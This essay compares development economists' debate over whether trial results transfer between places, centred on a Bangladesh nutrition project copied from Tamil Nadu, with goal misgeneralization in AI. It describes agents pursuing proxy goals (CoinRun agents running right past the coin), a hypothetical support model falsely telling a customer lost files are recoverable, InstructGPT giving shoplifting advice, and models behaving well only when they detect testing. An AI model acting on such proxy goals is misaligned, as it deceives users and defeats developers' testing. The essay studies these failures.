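# External validity in development economics and goal misgeneralization in AI

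## When a result found in one place should hold in another

External validity is the extent to which a result found in one population, setting or time holds in another. In 1957 the psychologist Donald Campbell distinguished it from internal validity, which a study has when its estimate of the causal effect is correct for the people studied. Development economists have argued about external validity for two decades because they run experiments in a few districts of a few countries, and governments and donors want to act on the findings in many others.

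Developers of AI systems face a similar question. They train a model, watch it behave well in tests, and then deploy it for use outside training and testing, where people will put it in situations that no test contained. One possible failure is goal misgeneralization, in which the model keeps its abilities but pursues a goal other than the one its developers meant to teach it. The economists and philosophers who argued about trials had people and programmes in mind, so applying their reasoning to trained models is an inference they did not make.

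*External Validity* (Findley, Kikuta and Denly 2021) distinguishes generalizability from transportability. Generalizability is whether a result from a sample holds in the population the sample came from, as when a survey of some villages in a district stands for the whole district. Transportability is whether the result holds in a different population, which is usually harder to establish. Findley, Kikuta and Denly coded more than 1,000 randomly chosen social science articles from twelve journals and found that roughly 65 percent mentioned external validity, but very few discussed it separately.

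### What a trial measures

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers use a lottery to decide which participants receive a programme, and later compare those who received it with those who did not. This lets them estimate the average treatment effect, which is the mean difference the programme makes across everyone in the study. They estimate a mean because nobody can observe the effect on a single person. A child either got the extra lessons or did not, so researchers cannot see the score she would have had in the other case.

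The lottery avoids this problem. The difference between the two group means is an unbiased estimate of the average effect, meaning that it would be right on average if researchers could repeat the lottery many times with the same participants. In the one run they have, chance may put more of the quick learners in one group, and the standard error gives an idea of how far off the estimate could be. In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), Cartwright and the economist Angus Deaton call the result remarkable because it assumes so little. Researchers need no theory of how the programme works and no list of the other things that affect the outcome.

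A trial can be run without knowing why a programme works, so it can produce a sound estimate of the programme's effect without explaining it. That estimate describes the people in the trial, who are often simply the ones the researchers could reach.

### From "it worked there" to "it will work here"

Deaton's co-author, the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright (2013), in *Evidence, Argument and Prediction*, asks what else must be true before a trial's result counts as evidence about somewhere else. Her answer is an argument with three premises:

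1. The programme can play a causal role in producing the outcome there, where the trial took place.
2. If it can play that role there, it can play it here.
3. The support factors it needs are present for at least some people here.

If all three premises hold, the programme will improve the outcome for some people here. A good trial establishes only the premise about "there", and however rigorous the trial is, the conclusion is no more certain than the least certain premise. Organisations such as the What Works Clearinghouse, run by the US Department of Education, check that trials are sound before they list a programme as effective. Cartwright complains that nobody keeps a comparable store of evidence for the other two premises.

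A support factor is a condition that must be present for a cause to produce its effect. For example, a lit match produces a bonfire only if there is also a good stack of logs and brush (Cartwright and Stegenga, *A Theory of Evidence for Evidence-Based Policy*, 2011). Cartwright and Stegenga add that although centuries of study have established that magnets lift things, no one would hire an industrial magnet to clear a load of rubbish without first looking at the rubbish. The effect does not occur if even one support factor is missing, so in *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013), Cartwright asks that the same individuals have the complete set.

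The premise about causal role is a separate requirement, and it can fail even where resources are plentiful. Pressing a toaster's lever browns bread, but pressing an accelerator pedal, which is also a lever, does not, because the rest of the machine is different. Deaton and Cartwright's social example is a programme that motivates people with the prospect of promotion, tried in a state whose political system prevents anyone from advancing. The causal role can also be intact while a support factor is missing. Cash payments to parents who take their children to a clinic may do nothing for health if the clinic does not function, even where parents want both the money and healthy children. A nutrition project brought to Bangladesh from Tamil Nadu is the best-known case in this literature of a success that did not repeat.

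To justify the premise about the causal role, we mostly need theory. It should give an account of the mechanism, which is the series of steps by which the cause produces its effect, and reasons to think those steps are the same in both places. For the premise about support factors, we need theory to identify the factors and local knowledge to determine who has them.

### The model and an example

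The argument so far delivers only "some people will benefit". To get at how much, it helps to write down an outcome for each person i:

Y(i) = a(i) + b(i) × T(i)

Here Y(i) is the outcome, such as a test score. T(i) is 1 if the person receives the programme and 0 if not. The baseline a(i) is what the outcome would be without the programme, and b(i) is the programme's effect on that person, which depends on the person's support factors. The average treatment effect is the mean of b(i). Cartwright uses an equation of this kind, as do Deaton and Cartwright, who conclude that two populations have the same average effect if and only if the net contribution of their support factors is the same on average. There is seldom any reason to expect this, because support factors depend so much on local circumstances.

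Suppose a programme raises an outcome by 10 for people who have a single support factor and by 0 for everyone else. At the study site, 80 percent of people have the factor, so the average effect is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. At the new site, only 20 percent have it, so the average effect falls to 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2.

Nothing went wrong with the trial in this example, and all three of Cartwright's premises are true. The programme does work here, for one person in five. But a ministry that needs an average gain of 5 to justify the expense should pay for it there and not here, and the news that the programme "works" in both places would not help the ministry to see this. (Nobody in either place gains 8 or 2, incidentally. Everyone gains 10 or nothing.)

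Real programmes show the same kind of spread. Conditional cash transfers, which pay families on condition that their children attend school or get vaccinated, are often cited as an example of a result that holds across countries. Deaton and Cartwright cite 29 estimates of their effect on school attendance in various countries. The estimates range from −8 to +38 percentage points, and all but four are positive, as expected. A programme in a new country would therefore probably raise attendance, but the size of the effect is hard to predict.

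A policy can also change the support factors it depends on. California cut class sizes across the whole state so quickly that schools had to rush to hire large numbers of new teachers, and teaching quality fell. Small classes need good teaching to raise reading scores, so Cartwright and Stegenga suggest that the reform may have failed because it weakened its own support factor. A trial in a few hundred classrooms would not have revealed this problem, because it would have needed too few new teachers to cause a shortage.

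The comparison group can also differ between places. A package of livestock, training and support for very poor households had largely positive and lasting effects in five of the six countries in a joint study, but a separate trial in South India did not find these effects. Deaton and Cartwright report that the control group there had access to much the same benefits from other sources. The South Indian trial was therefore comparing the package with a better alternative than the joint study had.

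### Carrying the number across

If researchers know which factor matters, they can correct for it. They split the trial's participants into groups by that factor, estimate the effect within each group, and average the group effects again using the new population's shares:

effect here = Σ (share of group g here) × (effect in group g there)

The sum runs over all the groups. In the example, the trial would give an effect of 10 for people with the factor and 0 for people without it. A survey here would show that these groups make up 20 and 80 percent of the population, so the formula gives 2 without a second trial. Deaton and Cartwright describe this method, called reweighting, with some reserve. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (Athey and Imbens 2016) treats it more favorably, as one of the main ways to compare effects between places.

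Deaton and Cartwright are cautious about the formula because of what it assumes. First, the groups must capture all the factors that change the effect. Suppose the researchers in the example had split their sample by sex, and that men and women there were equally likely to have the factor that matters. They would find an effect of 8 in both groups. Reweighting to any mix of men and women would then give 8 again, so the estimate would look adjusted even though the true effect here is 2.

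The factor must also vary within the trial. If everyone in the trial had had it, the average would have been 10, and the trial could not have shown what happens without it. Conditions such as that year's inflation rate, the climate, and the government in office are often the same for everyone in a trial. If none of the participants lived through high inflation, reweighting them cannot show what the result would be under it.

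Lastly, the same equation has to hold in both places, so that a person in the new place would respond as someone with the same support factors did in the trial. This is Cartwright's premise about the causal role, and the formula gives no way to test it. Deaton and Cartwright find it ironic that the trial's great attraction was working without prior knowledge of the causal structure, yet using its result elsewhere requires that knowledge.

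### The dispute over trials

Economists agree on this arithmetic, but they disagree about how much a trial from elsewhere helps someone who does not know the shares or which factor to look for.

Deaton and Cartwright object to assuming that a trial's average result will hold elsewhere until somebody proves otherwise, but they don't oppose trials themselves. The RAND health insurance experiment in the United States found that medical spending fell by 0.1 to 0.2 percent for each one percent rise in what patients had to pay. Policy analysts then treated the figure almost as a constant, though later researchers reported that they could not reproduce it. Deaton and Cartwright would rather see trials used to test and build theories, where even a result that fails to repeat is useful if someone finds out why. Their advice is hard to apply in practice because an official who must choose between programmes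 this year seldom has the theory they ask for, and knowing that everything depends on support factors does not tell her which ones matter.

Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, who helped to make randomised trials a standard tool of development economics, propose running more trials in other places to learn whether a result holds there. Cartwright doubts that repetition is enough. Physicists can generalise from one good measurement of an electron's charge because they have reason to think all electrons are alike. Seeing many white swans is a much weaker basis for generalising, and she thinks social programmes are more like swans. The worked example gives some support to both views. Two more trials in places where 80 percent have the factor would each give 8, which could wrongly suggest that the result holds everywhere. One trial in a place where 20 percent have it would give 2, and the contrast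 would lead people to look for the cause. The number of trials therefore matters less than whether they differ in ways that might affect the result, and researchers need some theory to choose those differences.

In *Better LATE Than Nothing*, Imbens (2009) replied to an earlier attack by Deaton and put randomised experiments "at the very top" of the hierarchy of evidence, for questions that an experiment can address. He concedes that external validity is a bigger problem in economics than in medicine. His main example is a Californian policymaker considering smaller classes, who has an experiment from Tennessee, a study from Israel that exploits a rule about class size, and a study of natural variation in Connecticut. None answers the Californian question. Imbens would let each of them raise his estimate of the benefit in California, by an amount that depends on how credible the study is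 and how closely its date, pupils and outcomes match the Californian ones. Later, with Athey, he added that observational studies don't guarantee external validity either, so the problem is no reason to prefer them. In *Comments On*, a reply to Deaton and Cartwright, Imbens (2018) was still more optimistic than they were, and worried that their criticism would undo a real gain in credibility. Imbens and Cartwright disagree less than their tone suggests. Imbens leaves open how far a study from elsewhere should move the estimate, and Cartwright's premises list what one would need to know to decide. A policymaker relying only on the three studies in Imbens's example would have had no warning about the hiring of teachers.

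The development economist Lant Pritchett (2021), in *Let's Take the Con Out of Randomized Control Trials in Development*, is more sceptical than any of them. He starts with the raw gap in learning between private and public school pupils, which varies widely across countries. Each raw gap combines the true effect of private schooling with a bias, since families who choose private schools differ from those who do not. The effects, the biases or both must therefore vary across countries. Anyone who applies one rigorous estimate to every country is assuming that all the variation comes from bias, and Pritchett sees no grounds for that.

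Pritchett then compares two ways of predicting the effect in each country: applying the rigorous estimate everywhere, or using each country's own non-experimental figure despite its bias. The rigorous estimate had a typical error three times as large. He had earlier made a similar comparison for microcredit with Justin Sandefur. To use invented numbers, if true effects typically lie 6 points from their average, even a perfect estimate of that average misses by 6 in a typical country, while a local figure with a bias of 2 misses by 2. Which method is more accurate depends on whether the variation in effects is larger than the biases, and that will differ from one subject to the next. The threefold figure rests on assumptions, which Pritchett calls plausible, about true effects that no one has observed in every country. It is good evidence against always trusting a distant trial, but much weaker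 evidence for always trusting the local survey. Pritchett does not propose the second rule, and wants decision-makers to use all the evidence they have.

### Two questions of transfer in AI

The question of whether a result in AI safety will hold elsewhere can mean two things, and each needs different evidence.

One question in AI is whether a training method that worked on one model will work on another. This is close to the economists' problem. The method corresponds to the development programme, the models to the people who receive it, and the laboratory to the charity or ministry that implements it. The support factors might include a model's size, the data used in its early training, or the other training it went through. A laboratory that tries a method on two models has only two cases to generalize from, like an economist who has studied two villages, even if it tests each model on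 thousands of questions.

The other question is whether a single model's good behaviour in tests will continue in deployment, where the same model faces different situations. The reweighting formula still roughly applies, with kinds of situation in place of groups of people. The overall rate of good behaviour in deployment is the average of the rates in each kind of situation, weighted by how often each kind comes up. The formula also breaks down in the same way if a kind of situation never occurred in training or testing, because there is no rate to weight.

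Goal misgeneralization is one way this second sort of transfer can fail. In reinforcement learning, developers score a system's behaviour with a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system that was rewarded for pursuing the intended goal keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a different goal there. A system's "goal" here means the aim that best predicts its behaviour, whether or not it has wants or feelings.

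Goal misgeneralization can occur only if another goal, called a proxy goal, earned the same reward as the intended goal during training. The standard example is game-playing agents that were meant to collect a coin but learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had always been. If training includes no distinguishing situations, in which the two goals call for different behaviour, the reward does not favour either goal. Similarly, a trial in which everyone has the support factor cannot show whether the result depends on it.

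Goal misgeneralization is easy to confuse with a wrongly specified reward, but it can happen even when the reward is correct. If developers reward a technical support model whenever a request is marked as closed, it may learn to close requests without solving anything. That reward is wrong because it rewards the bad behaviour from the start and would continue to do so. Now suppose that the developers reward the model only when an engineer confirms that the fault is fixed, but that every customer in training whose fault was fixed was also pleased. The model might learn to please customers. In deployment, a customer asks whether some lost files can be recovered. The model says that they can when they cannot, although it is able to give the right answer and the engineer's check would not have rewarded this one.

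A rough way to tell a wrong reward from a misgeneralized goal is to score the bad behaviour with the training reward. If the behaviour scores well, the reward was at fault. If it scores badly and the system is clearly still capable, the goal misgeneralized. The test is rough because a reward often has no clear value outside the situations it was built for, especially when it came from human judges who never considered the new situation. A wrong reward needs correcting, whereas a misgeneralized goal calls for training situations in which the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behaviour.

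Good behaviour in tests can also fail to carry over to deployment for other reasons. A model may lack the skill for an unfamiliar task, or it may behave well in tests because it can distinguish them from deployment. Whether a method works on other models is a separate question from whether each model's behaviour in tests continues in deployment. A method could improve the test results of every model it was tried on, and so transfer as well as any programme in economics, while each of those models behaved differently in use.

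## Nutrition advice taken from Tamil Nadu to Bangladesh

In 1995 the World Bank approved a loan to Bangladesh for a project to reduce malnutrition, mainly by teaching mothers how to feed their children and themselves. The Bank had supported a similar project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, where malnutrition had fallen quickly. In Bangladesh, staff weighed nine in ten young children in their areas, and mothers learned some of what the staff taught them, but malnutrition ended up barely lower than elsewhere.

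The evaluators' figures only partly support Cartwright's explanation that the advice went to the wrong member of the family.

### The success in Tamil Nadu

The project in Tamil Nadu began in 1980. Its designers believed that malnutrition came mostly from the way families cared for small children, and only sometimes from poverty, famine or disease, so they built the project around teaching. It had about 9,000 village centres, each serving about 1,500 people and run by a local woman. Where possible, she was poor but had well-nourished children, so she could show her neighbours what they could do with little money. Every month she weighed the children aged 6 to 36 months. If a child was severely underweight or gaining too little weight, she gave the child extra food at the centre every day for at least three months, and explained to the mother why this child needed it and another did not.

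The Tamil Nadu evidence comes from the World Bank's *Tamil Nadu Integrated Nutrition Project* (1994), a study by the department that evaluates the Bank's lending. The evaluators used service records from a sample of centres to compare the weights of enrolled children in 1982, 1986 and 1990. The share of children below 75 percent of the reference weight for their age fell by 2.1 to 3.0 percentage points a year, depending on when the project had reached the district. Nobody ran a randomised trial, although *Making your policy work for you*, a summary of a talk by Cartwright, credits the result to one.

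The evaluators had no proper control areas, so they used other districts, trends in the rest of India and rising incomes to judge what would have happened anyway. They concluded that nutrition programmes had caused between half and three quarters of the decline in malnutrition. One of these comparisons is weaker than they suggested. A separate survey found that malnutrition had fallen by 0.3 to 1.1 points a year in three districts without the project, and the evaluators called the improvement in project areas several times greater. But the same survey found a fall of 0.8 to 2.0 points a year in five project districts. The simple averages are about 1.4 points with the project and 0.7 without it, which is still a sizeable difference, though it rests on small samples.

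The project probably worked in Tamil Nadu, but nobody knew which part of it had worked. In 1994 the Bank was still planning an experiment that would leave out the food, to find out whether weighing and advice were enough. The evaluators attributed the success to careful management. Village workers had 60 days of training before they started and two more days every two months, each supervisor oversaw ten workers, and the state had developed and run the project itself.

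### The copy in Bangladesh

Howard White and his team at the same department wrote two World Bank reports on what happened next, both published in 2005. *Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* deals mostly with design and management, and *Maintaining Momentum to 2015?* with the effects.

The Bank modelled the new project on the one in Tamil Nadu. It had settled on the core of the design (weighing, extra food and advice) by 1992, two years before the evaluation of the original project appeared. But in its own 1985 study of Bangladesh, the Bank had called malnutrition "essentially a poverty and rural employment generation problem" and given nutrition education one paragraph in 54 pages. By 1995, in the appraisal that justified the loan, the Bank held that the way families fed young children mattered at least as much as poverty did.

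The government worried about the cost of paying village workers and suggested a smaller pilot. British aid officials questioned the whole approach and wanted a better understanding of malnutrition in Bangladesh first. Bank staff responded with a video, presentations and trips for officials to see projects in Tamil Nadu and Indonesia. As concessions, they also cut the project from 70 sub-districts to 40, out of 480 in the country, and agreed to expand in phases so that they could apply lessons from each phase to the next. The charity Save the Children later accused the Bank of a "blueprint approach" that made little effort to adapt the design to local circumstances, and White found good reasons to agree.

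Work in the villages started in November 1996. The project's promoters, local mothers with at least eight years of schooling, weighed children under two every month, gave extra food to malnourished children and pregnant women, and offered advice. The project aimed to cut severe malnutrition by 40 percent and moderate malnutrition by 25 percent.

### Following the chain

To find out where the project had fallen short, White's team listed the steps needed for it to work. The right people had to hear the advice, learn from it and act on it, and the new habits had to improve nutrition. For the extra food to help, the right children had to receive it and eat it on top of their usual meals.

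The program's most successful step was getting children to weighing sessions. According to the World Bank figures, over 90 percent came at least sometimes and 88 percent came regularly. The advice reached fewer people. Weighing sessions were too chaotic for counselling, so the promoters gave advice at other meetings, but over a third of the mothers whose children were getting extra food said they had neither discussed nutrition with a promoter nor attended a meeting about it.

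Knowledge did improve. In project areas, 63 percent of women said a baby should have colostrum, the mother's first milk, against 52 percent in comparison areas. After adjusting for education and other differences, the team estimated that simply living in a project area raised a woman's chance of knowing a given piece of advice by 7 percent, and that participating fully raised it by 10 to 23 percent.

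In the project areas, 94 percent of women said they knew they should avoid hard work during pregnancy, but only 53 percent avoided it. The gap between knowledge and practice was about as wide in the comparison areas. More women followed the advice in the project areas because more of them knew it, but the project did little to get women who already knew the advice to follow it.

About 70 percent of the children who qualified for the food did not get it, and only 26 percent of the children who enrolled stayed for the recommended three months. If the children who qualified dropped out at the same rate as the others, about 8 percent of them received the full course. Among the women, 32 percent said they had shared their food, and many of the rest ate it in place of an ordinary meal. Sharing and substitution were easy because at least half of the women and a quarter of the children ate the food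 at home instead of at the feeding sessions as planned.

The team estimated the effect on nutrition by matching the project areas with similar areas from a national survey. By the midterm in 1998, the project had reduced malnutrition by at most 5 percent. By the end the effect was smaller, and on most measures the team could not distinguish it from chance. Pregnant women gained about a kilogram more than they otherwise would have, which other research suggests adds only 20 grams to a baby's birth weight. The extra food helped the children who ate it, especially the most malnourished. There was only weak evidence that the advice, the central part of the project, had any effect on children's nutrition.

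The effect shrank partly because other areas caught up, as families outside the project were eating better too. Rice harvests grew rapidly in the late 1990s, and the real price of rice fell by 14 percent over the decade and by another 15 percent between 1999 and 2002.

A simple comparison over time would have hidden this. In the project's own evaluation, severe malnutrition in project areas fell by 61 percent between 1996 and 2003, far more than the target, although moderate malnutrition rose. By the end, however, the difference from comparison areas was no longer statistically significant. The Tamil Nadu figures also came from a comparison over time, with rougher adjustments for what was happening elsewhere. Some of the contrast between the two projects may therefore come from how evaluators measured them.

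The Bank relied on such figures when it decided to expand. Monitoring data from the sub-districts showed high attendance and large falls in severe malnutrition. After its president visited in mid-1998, the Bank decided to prepare a national project without waiting for the midterm or final results. The evaluation surveys later suggested that the monitoring data had exaggerated the benefits, though "not to an unusual extent", according to the World Bank assessment. The promise to learn between phases was not kept either. The third phase began in March 1999, the same month the final draft of the midterm report came out.

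Expanding the project nationwide also meant a second transfer, from the sub-districts where it had run to the rest of Bangladesh. The project had chosen sub-districts with high immunisation rates and excluded the most disaster-prone ones, and before it began, children there were already somewhat taller and heavier for their age than children elsewhere. Even a clear success in those sub-districts would not have shown what to expect in the others.

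### Whom to advise

Many mothers in rural Bangladesh do not control what their children eat. In the World Bank report's survey data, only one woman in five decided alone about her own and her children's health, and only one in ten did so among those who lived with their mother-in-law. Two thirds of women decided alone what to cook, but men did the shopping, and only 17 percent of married women in households headed by men were responsible for decisions about daily purchases. The Bank's appraisal mentioned mothers 35 times, and husbands and mothers-in-law once each. The project set up a discussion group for married couples, but White's team found only wives there.

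Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, builds on this finding. She supposes that the planners expected India and Bangladesh to share a common-sense principle, and then corrects it twice:

1. Children's nutrition improves when their mothers know more about nutrition and the project supplies food.
2. Children's nutrition improves when their mothers know more about nutrition and the children get food on top of their usual meals.
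3. A child's nutrition improves when better knowledge goes to someone who gives the child additional food, controls what the household buys, controls how it is shared out, and puts the child's interests first in doing so.

On her account, the first principle held in Tamil Nadu but failed in Bangladesh because the project's food often replaced a meal. The third might hold in both places. If it does, the planners' mistake was to describe the cause too concretely. In Tamil Nadu, "the mother" and "the person who controls the child's food" were the same woman, so the project's success there could not show which description mattered.

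Cartwright compares this to moving up and down a ladder of abstraction, and gives an example from geometry. An object that moves freely on a surface takes the shortest path. On a sphere the shortest path is a great circle, like the equator, so someone who had only studied spheres might conclude that free objects move in great circles. That rule holds on every sphere but fails on a flat table. The more abstract rule, that free objects take the shortest path, holds on both.

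Before anyone can use an abstract principle, they have to work out what it refers to in a particular place. Rol and Cartwright (2012), in *Warranting the use of causal claims*, propose "counselling the person who distributes food" as the description that might have worked in both countries, and add that in Mayfair, a rich part of London, this person is likely to be the nanny. Planners can learn from this principle that they need to find out who distributes food in a Bangladeshi village, but not who that person is.

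Hardie and Cartwright (2012), in *Evidence alone is not enough*, a short version of their book on evidence-based policy, call this vertical search. They pair it with horizontal search, which means looking for the support factors the cause needs once planners have described it correctly. For nutrition advice, Rol and Cartwright suggest that the person who shares out the food must understand and believe the advice and care above all about the child's welfare, the advice must not offend a strong family norm, and there must be food to share out.

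A principle can be too abstract to be useful. "Do whatever makes the child eat better" is true everywhere but doesn't tell planners what to do. Cartwright complains that the economist Gary Becker could explain almost any behaviour as the pursuit of utility, because he could choose what counted as utility in each case. Her third principle runs a similar risk. Whenever advice fails, someone can add another condition to the principle, until no result could show it to be false. The principle is useful only if planners can check its conditions before seeing whether the children gain weight.

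### Other explanations

The evaluators found that the project had a small effect in Bangladesh. Hardie and Cartwright write that "Nothing happened" there, because the mother-in-law runs the family in Bangladesh, while the mother does in Tamil Nadu. But according to the evaluators' figures, only a minority of the women lived with their mother-in-law, and 42 percent of those who did still decided alone what to cook. The men who did the shopping were a more widespread obstacle.

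The evidence on the Indian side of the contrast is also thin. Hardie and Cartwright give no figures for who controls food in Tamil Nadu, and the World Bank evaluators attributed the success there to training and supervision rather than to mothers' authority at home. The evaluators believed little of the food had gone to other relatives, but they had no direct data.

Lack of time and money explains more of what White's team found. Among women who knew the advice on five recommended practices, the team compared those who followed it with those who did not. The main factors were farm work, the number of children to look after, and poverty. Mothers-in-law appear in the summary of results only under breastfeeding, where the project had weakened their influence. In interviews, women said they could not eat more during pregnancy because they lacked the resources, and could not rest because they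 had too much work and their families objected.

The families' objections do fit Cartwright's account, and so do two other findings. Women in households headed by a woman were more likely to follow the advice to avoid hard work. In the two more conservative sub-districts surveyed, women who lived with their mother-in-law were less likely to bring their children for weighing.

Poor delivery also mattered. The project used growth charts to decide which children to feed, but when researchers showed four charts to ten promoters, none recognised the one that showed healthy growth. Seventy percent of the children who qualified for food did not receive it. Teaching mothers-in-law would not have fixed either problem.

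White's two reports give different reasons for the disappointing result. The World Bank project assessment concludes that the main ones were poor implementation and mothers' lack of resources. According to the other report, published two months later, the design completely overlooked husbands and mothers-in-law, as well as women's nutrition before pregnancy, which affects birth weight more than weight gained during pregnancy. Nobody measured how much each problem contributed.

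Time and money are support factors too, so these rival explanations, if anything, illustrate Cartwright's general theory. But they count against the more specific claim that the project failed because it advised mothers, and against the idea that a better description of the audience would have been enough to save it.

An experiment could test the specific claim. Chawla and Suri designed one in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, described in *The role of the mother-in-law and social norms*, in which pregnant women received health information either privately or together with the mother-in-law they lived with. The outcomes were antenatal visits and the use of iron and folic acid tablets. The Bangladesh project tried a special package for newly married couples, which could have provided similar evidence. But it tried the package in only one sub-district, so no one could separate the effect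 of the package from the effect of the place.

### Hindsight, and what planners could have checked

A missing support factor is easy to name once a project has failed. Rol and Cartwright admit that the Bank's evaluators noticed the relevant causes only afterwards, and that expecting planners to foresee them is "a tall order", because putting a policy into practice always turns up new information. Planners will miss some causes whatever they do, and PEGNet, a network of poverty researchers, likewise expects evaluators to overlook some important factors.

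The more serious worry is that the method can explain any outcome. Rol and Cartwright discuss this problem for economists' predictions that hold "other things being equal". Unless there are rules about which other things count, a forecaster can always find one that changed and blame it for a failed prediction. Rol and Cartwright's own examples have the same problem. For a British microcredit scheme that copied a Polish one and failed, they list six differences, from easy credit cards to the rules on welfare benefits, but don't indicate which ones mattered. If the scheme had succeeded, they could have listed six similarities just as easily.

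We can separate foresight from hindsight by looking at what people wrote before the project began. The Bank's own study had named poverty as the main cause ten years earlier, but none of the early doubts that White records concerned the mother-in-law. Cartwright quotes White as saying that the evaluators identified her role by reading anthropological literature. The planners could presumably have done the same, but there is no sign that anyone suggested it.

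Newer methods are meant to start the search earlier. Williams (2018), in *External Validity and Policy Adaptation*, proposes that planners write out each step from activities to final outcomes, list the assumptions about context behind each step, and ask whether those assumptions hold in the new place. Cartwright, Munro and Kelters (2025), in *Does this policy work here?*, also ask planners to identify the derailers that could stop each step and the safeguards against them. Hardie and Cartwright recommend a premortem, in which planners imagine that the project has failed and ask how it happened.

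In Bangladesh, planners could have checked several of the links cheaply:

- **From knowledge to practice.** This link exists before any project does. A survey could have asked women what they knew and what they did. If the gap was already as wide as it later was in the comparison areas, planners would have seen that teaching alone could achieve little. UNICEF was already paying for a baseline survey when the Bank wrote its appraisal.
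- **Who controls the food.** The same survey could have asked who shops, who cooks and who serves the children.
- **The promoters' skill.** Ten promoters and four charts were enough to reveal the problem in 2004, and would have been enough at the end of the first training course.
- **A local precedent.** The Bangladeshi charity BRAC already ran a similar project in a place called Muktagacha. The Bank cited it to show that the design was not entirely new. A comparison of children there with children in nearby villages would have been evidence from Bangladesh itself.

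These checks would have shown that the chain was weak in places, but they could not have predicted an effect of 5 percent. They also depend on someone thinking of the right question. The smaller pilot that the government proposed would have avoided this problem, because a pilot with a good control group can reveal a disappointing result even if nobody has guessed the cause. But it would have had to run for long enough. The project still had a measurable effect on children's nutrition at its midterm in 1998, so a pilot that stopped at that stage would have looked more promising than the project turned out to be.

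## Game-playing agents trained to reach a coin

The nutrition project's success in Tamil Nadu was consistent with more than one of Cartwright's descriptions of its cause. AI researchers deliberately created a similar ambiguity in a video game, then removed it to find out what their agents had learned.

### Moving the coin

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the far right. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 standard levels and rewarded them only for reaching the coin. They then put the agents in levels where the coin was in a random reachable place.

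The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they often missed the coin on the way. When they did collect it, it seemed to be by accident. The researchers called this an objective robustness failure, then renamed it goal misgeneralization in the final version of the paper, published in 2022.

In *CoinRun*, a 2023 paper from the company Aligned AI, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment and measured how often the agent got the coin. Across 50,000 levels with moved coins, the agent got it 59 percent of the time. A policy that ignores the screen and moves or jumps to the right at random got it 55.5 percent of the time. The trained agent's small lead could easily come from being better at avoiding monsters. The random policy serves as a control group. Without it, 59 percent would look like partial success and be as misleading as the fall in malnutrition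 that the Bangladesh project measured in its own areas. Armstrong's team scored the game differently from Koch's, so the two teams' rates are not directly comparable.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar check by researchers at DeepMind. In their replication, the agent earned almost the same reward whether or not it could see the coin.

Koch's team trained more agents with the coin placed at random in 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of the levels. Even 2 percent cut the failures by about two thirds, and larger shares reduced them further. In the DeepMind version, agents trained with the coin scattered over only the last fifth of the level also found coins in the other four fifths, where no training coin had ever been. So the training levels did not have to cover every position in which the coin might later appear, as long as in enough of them the agent could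 run to the end without reaching the coin.

"Run to the end" is only one description of what the original agents had learned. Each agent had a part that chose its moves and a part that estimated the reward still to come. The estimate was much higher near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. Koch and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. Its moves therefore fit the goal "move right", while its estimates fit "reach the wall", two goals that also could not have been told apart in the standard levels.

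### The coin's place as a support factor

Cartwright's vocabulary fits Koch and colleagues' experiment, though they don't use it. Running right earns the full reward only if the coin is at the right-hand end of the level, so the coin's position is a support factor for that policy. The coin was there in every training level but not in most of the test levels. The policy was unchanged and as competent as before, much as the nutrition project could have given the same lessons in Bangladesh as in Tamil Nadu.

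One difference between the two fields makes the problem worse for AI developers. An economist usually tests a programme that somebody has already designed, whereas in reinforcement learning the training levels also produce the behaviour. A policy that depends on some constant feature of those levels loses no reward during training. If that policy is easier to learn, the agent may well learn it first.

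Shah and colleagues call such constants "fixed" features, and their main example is hypothetical. Before the COVID pandemic, an AI assistant learns to arrange a woman's meetings with friends, which always take place in restaurants. It might learn to book restaurants rather than whatever she prefers, and keep booking them during the pandemic, when she wants video calls. Its training data included no pandemic, just as an economist's trial may have included no period of high inflation. Many other things were also constant, such as the absence of a major world war, and it would be very hard to vary them all.

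Their paper also contains real cases, several of them outside games or only loosely connected with them:

- **Redundant questions.** The researchers gave Gopher, a language model, ten worked examples of arithmetic with exactly two unknowns. In each, the model asked for the unknown values and then answered. When they gave it 6 + 2, with no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. It had apparently picked up a rule of asking at least one question first.
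- **Following a bad guide.** An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it often had a partner that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that always went the wrong way, the agent followed it and lost reward continually, although it could observe the losses. Nobody had designed this agent to fail.
- **Too short a trial.** An agent had to collect apples while avoiding monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained in episodes of 25 steps, during which there were nearly always monsters about. In episodes of 200 steps it went on collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and got fewer apples. Training for 100 steps at a time solved the problem.
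- **Felling the forest.** An agent earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. While it was clumsy, chopping faster always paid. Once it became skilled it cut down nearly everything, and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned restraint.

The tree-chopping agent resembles California's class-size reform because its own success removed the condition it relied on. The agent with the shields illustrates why the results of a short pilot may not hold over a longer period.

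InstructGPT is a further but doubtful case of goal misgeneralization. This early OpenAI model, which human judges had trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Perhaps its training had contained mostly innocent questions, so that being informative earned as much reward as pursuing the intended goal. But the judges had instructions to put helpfulness first and may have rewarded answers like this one, in which case the reward was wrong and the goal did not misgeneralize.

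Shah's team built most of these examples to show that the failure can happen. As the team points out, the examples give little evidence of how often it happens in systems that nobody has set up to fail.

### Why a thousand successes may not help

Suppose that a developer has watched an agent collect the coin in a great many standard levels and wants to know which goal it learned. Bayes' rule gives the effect of each observation on the odds:

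odds after = odds before × P(observation if the goal is the coin) / P(observation if the goal is to run right)

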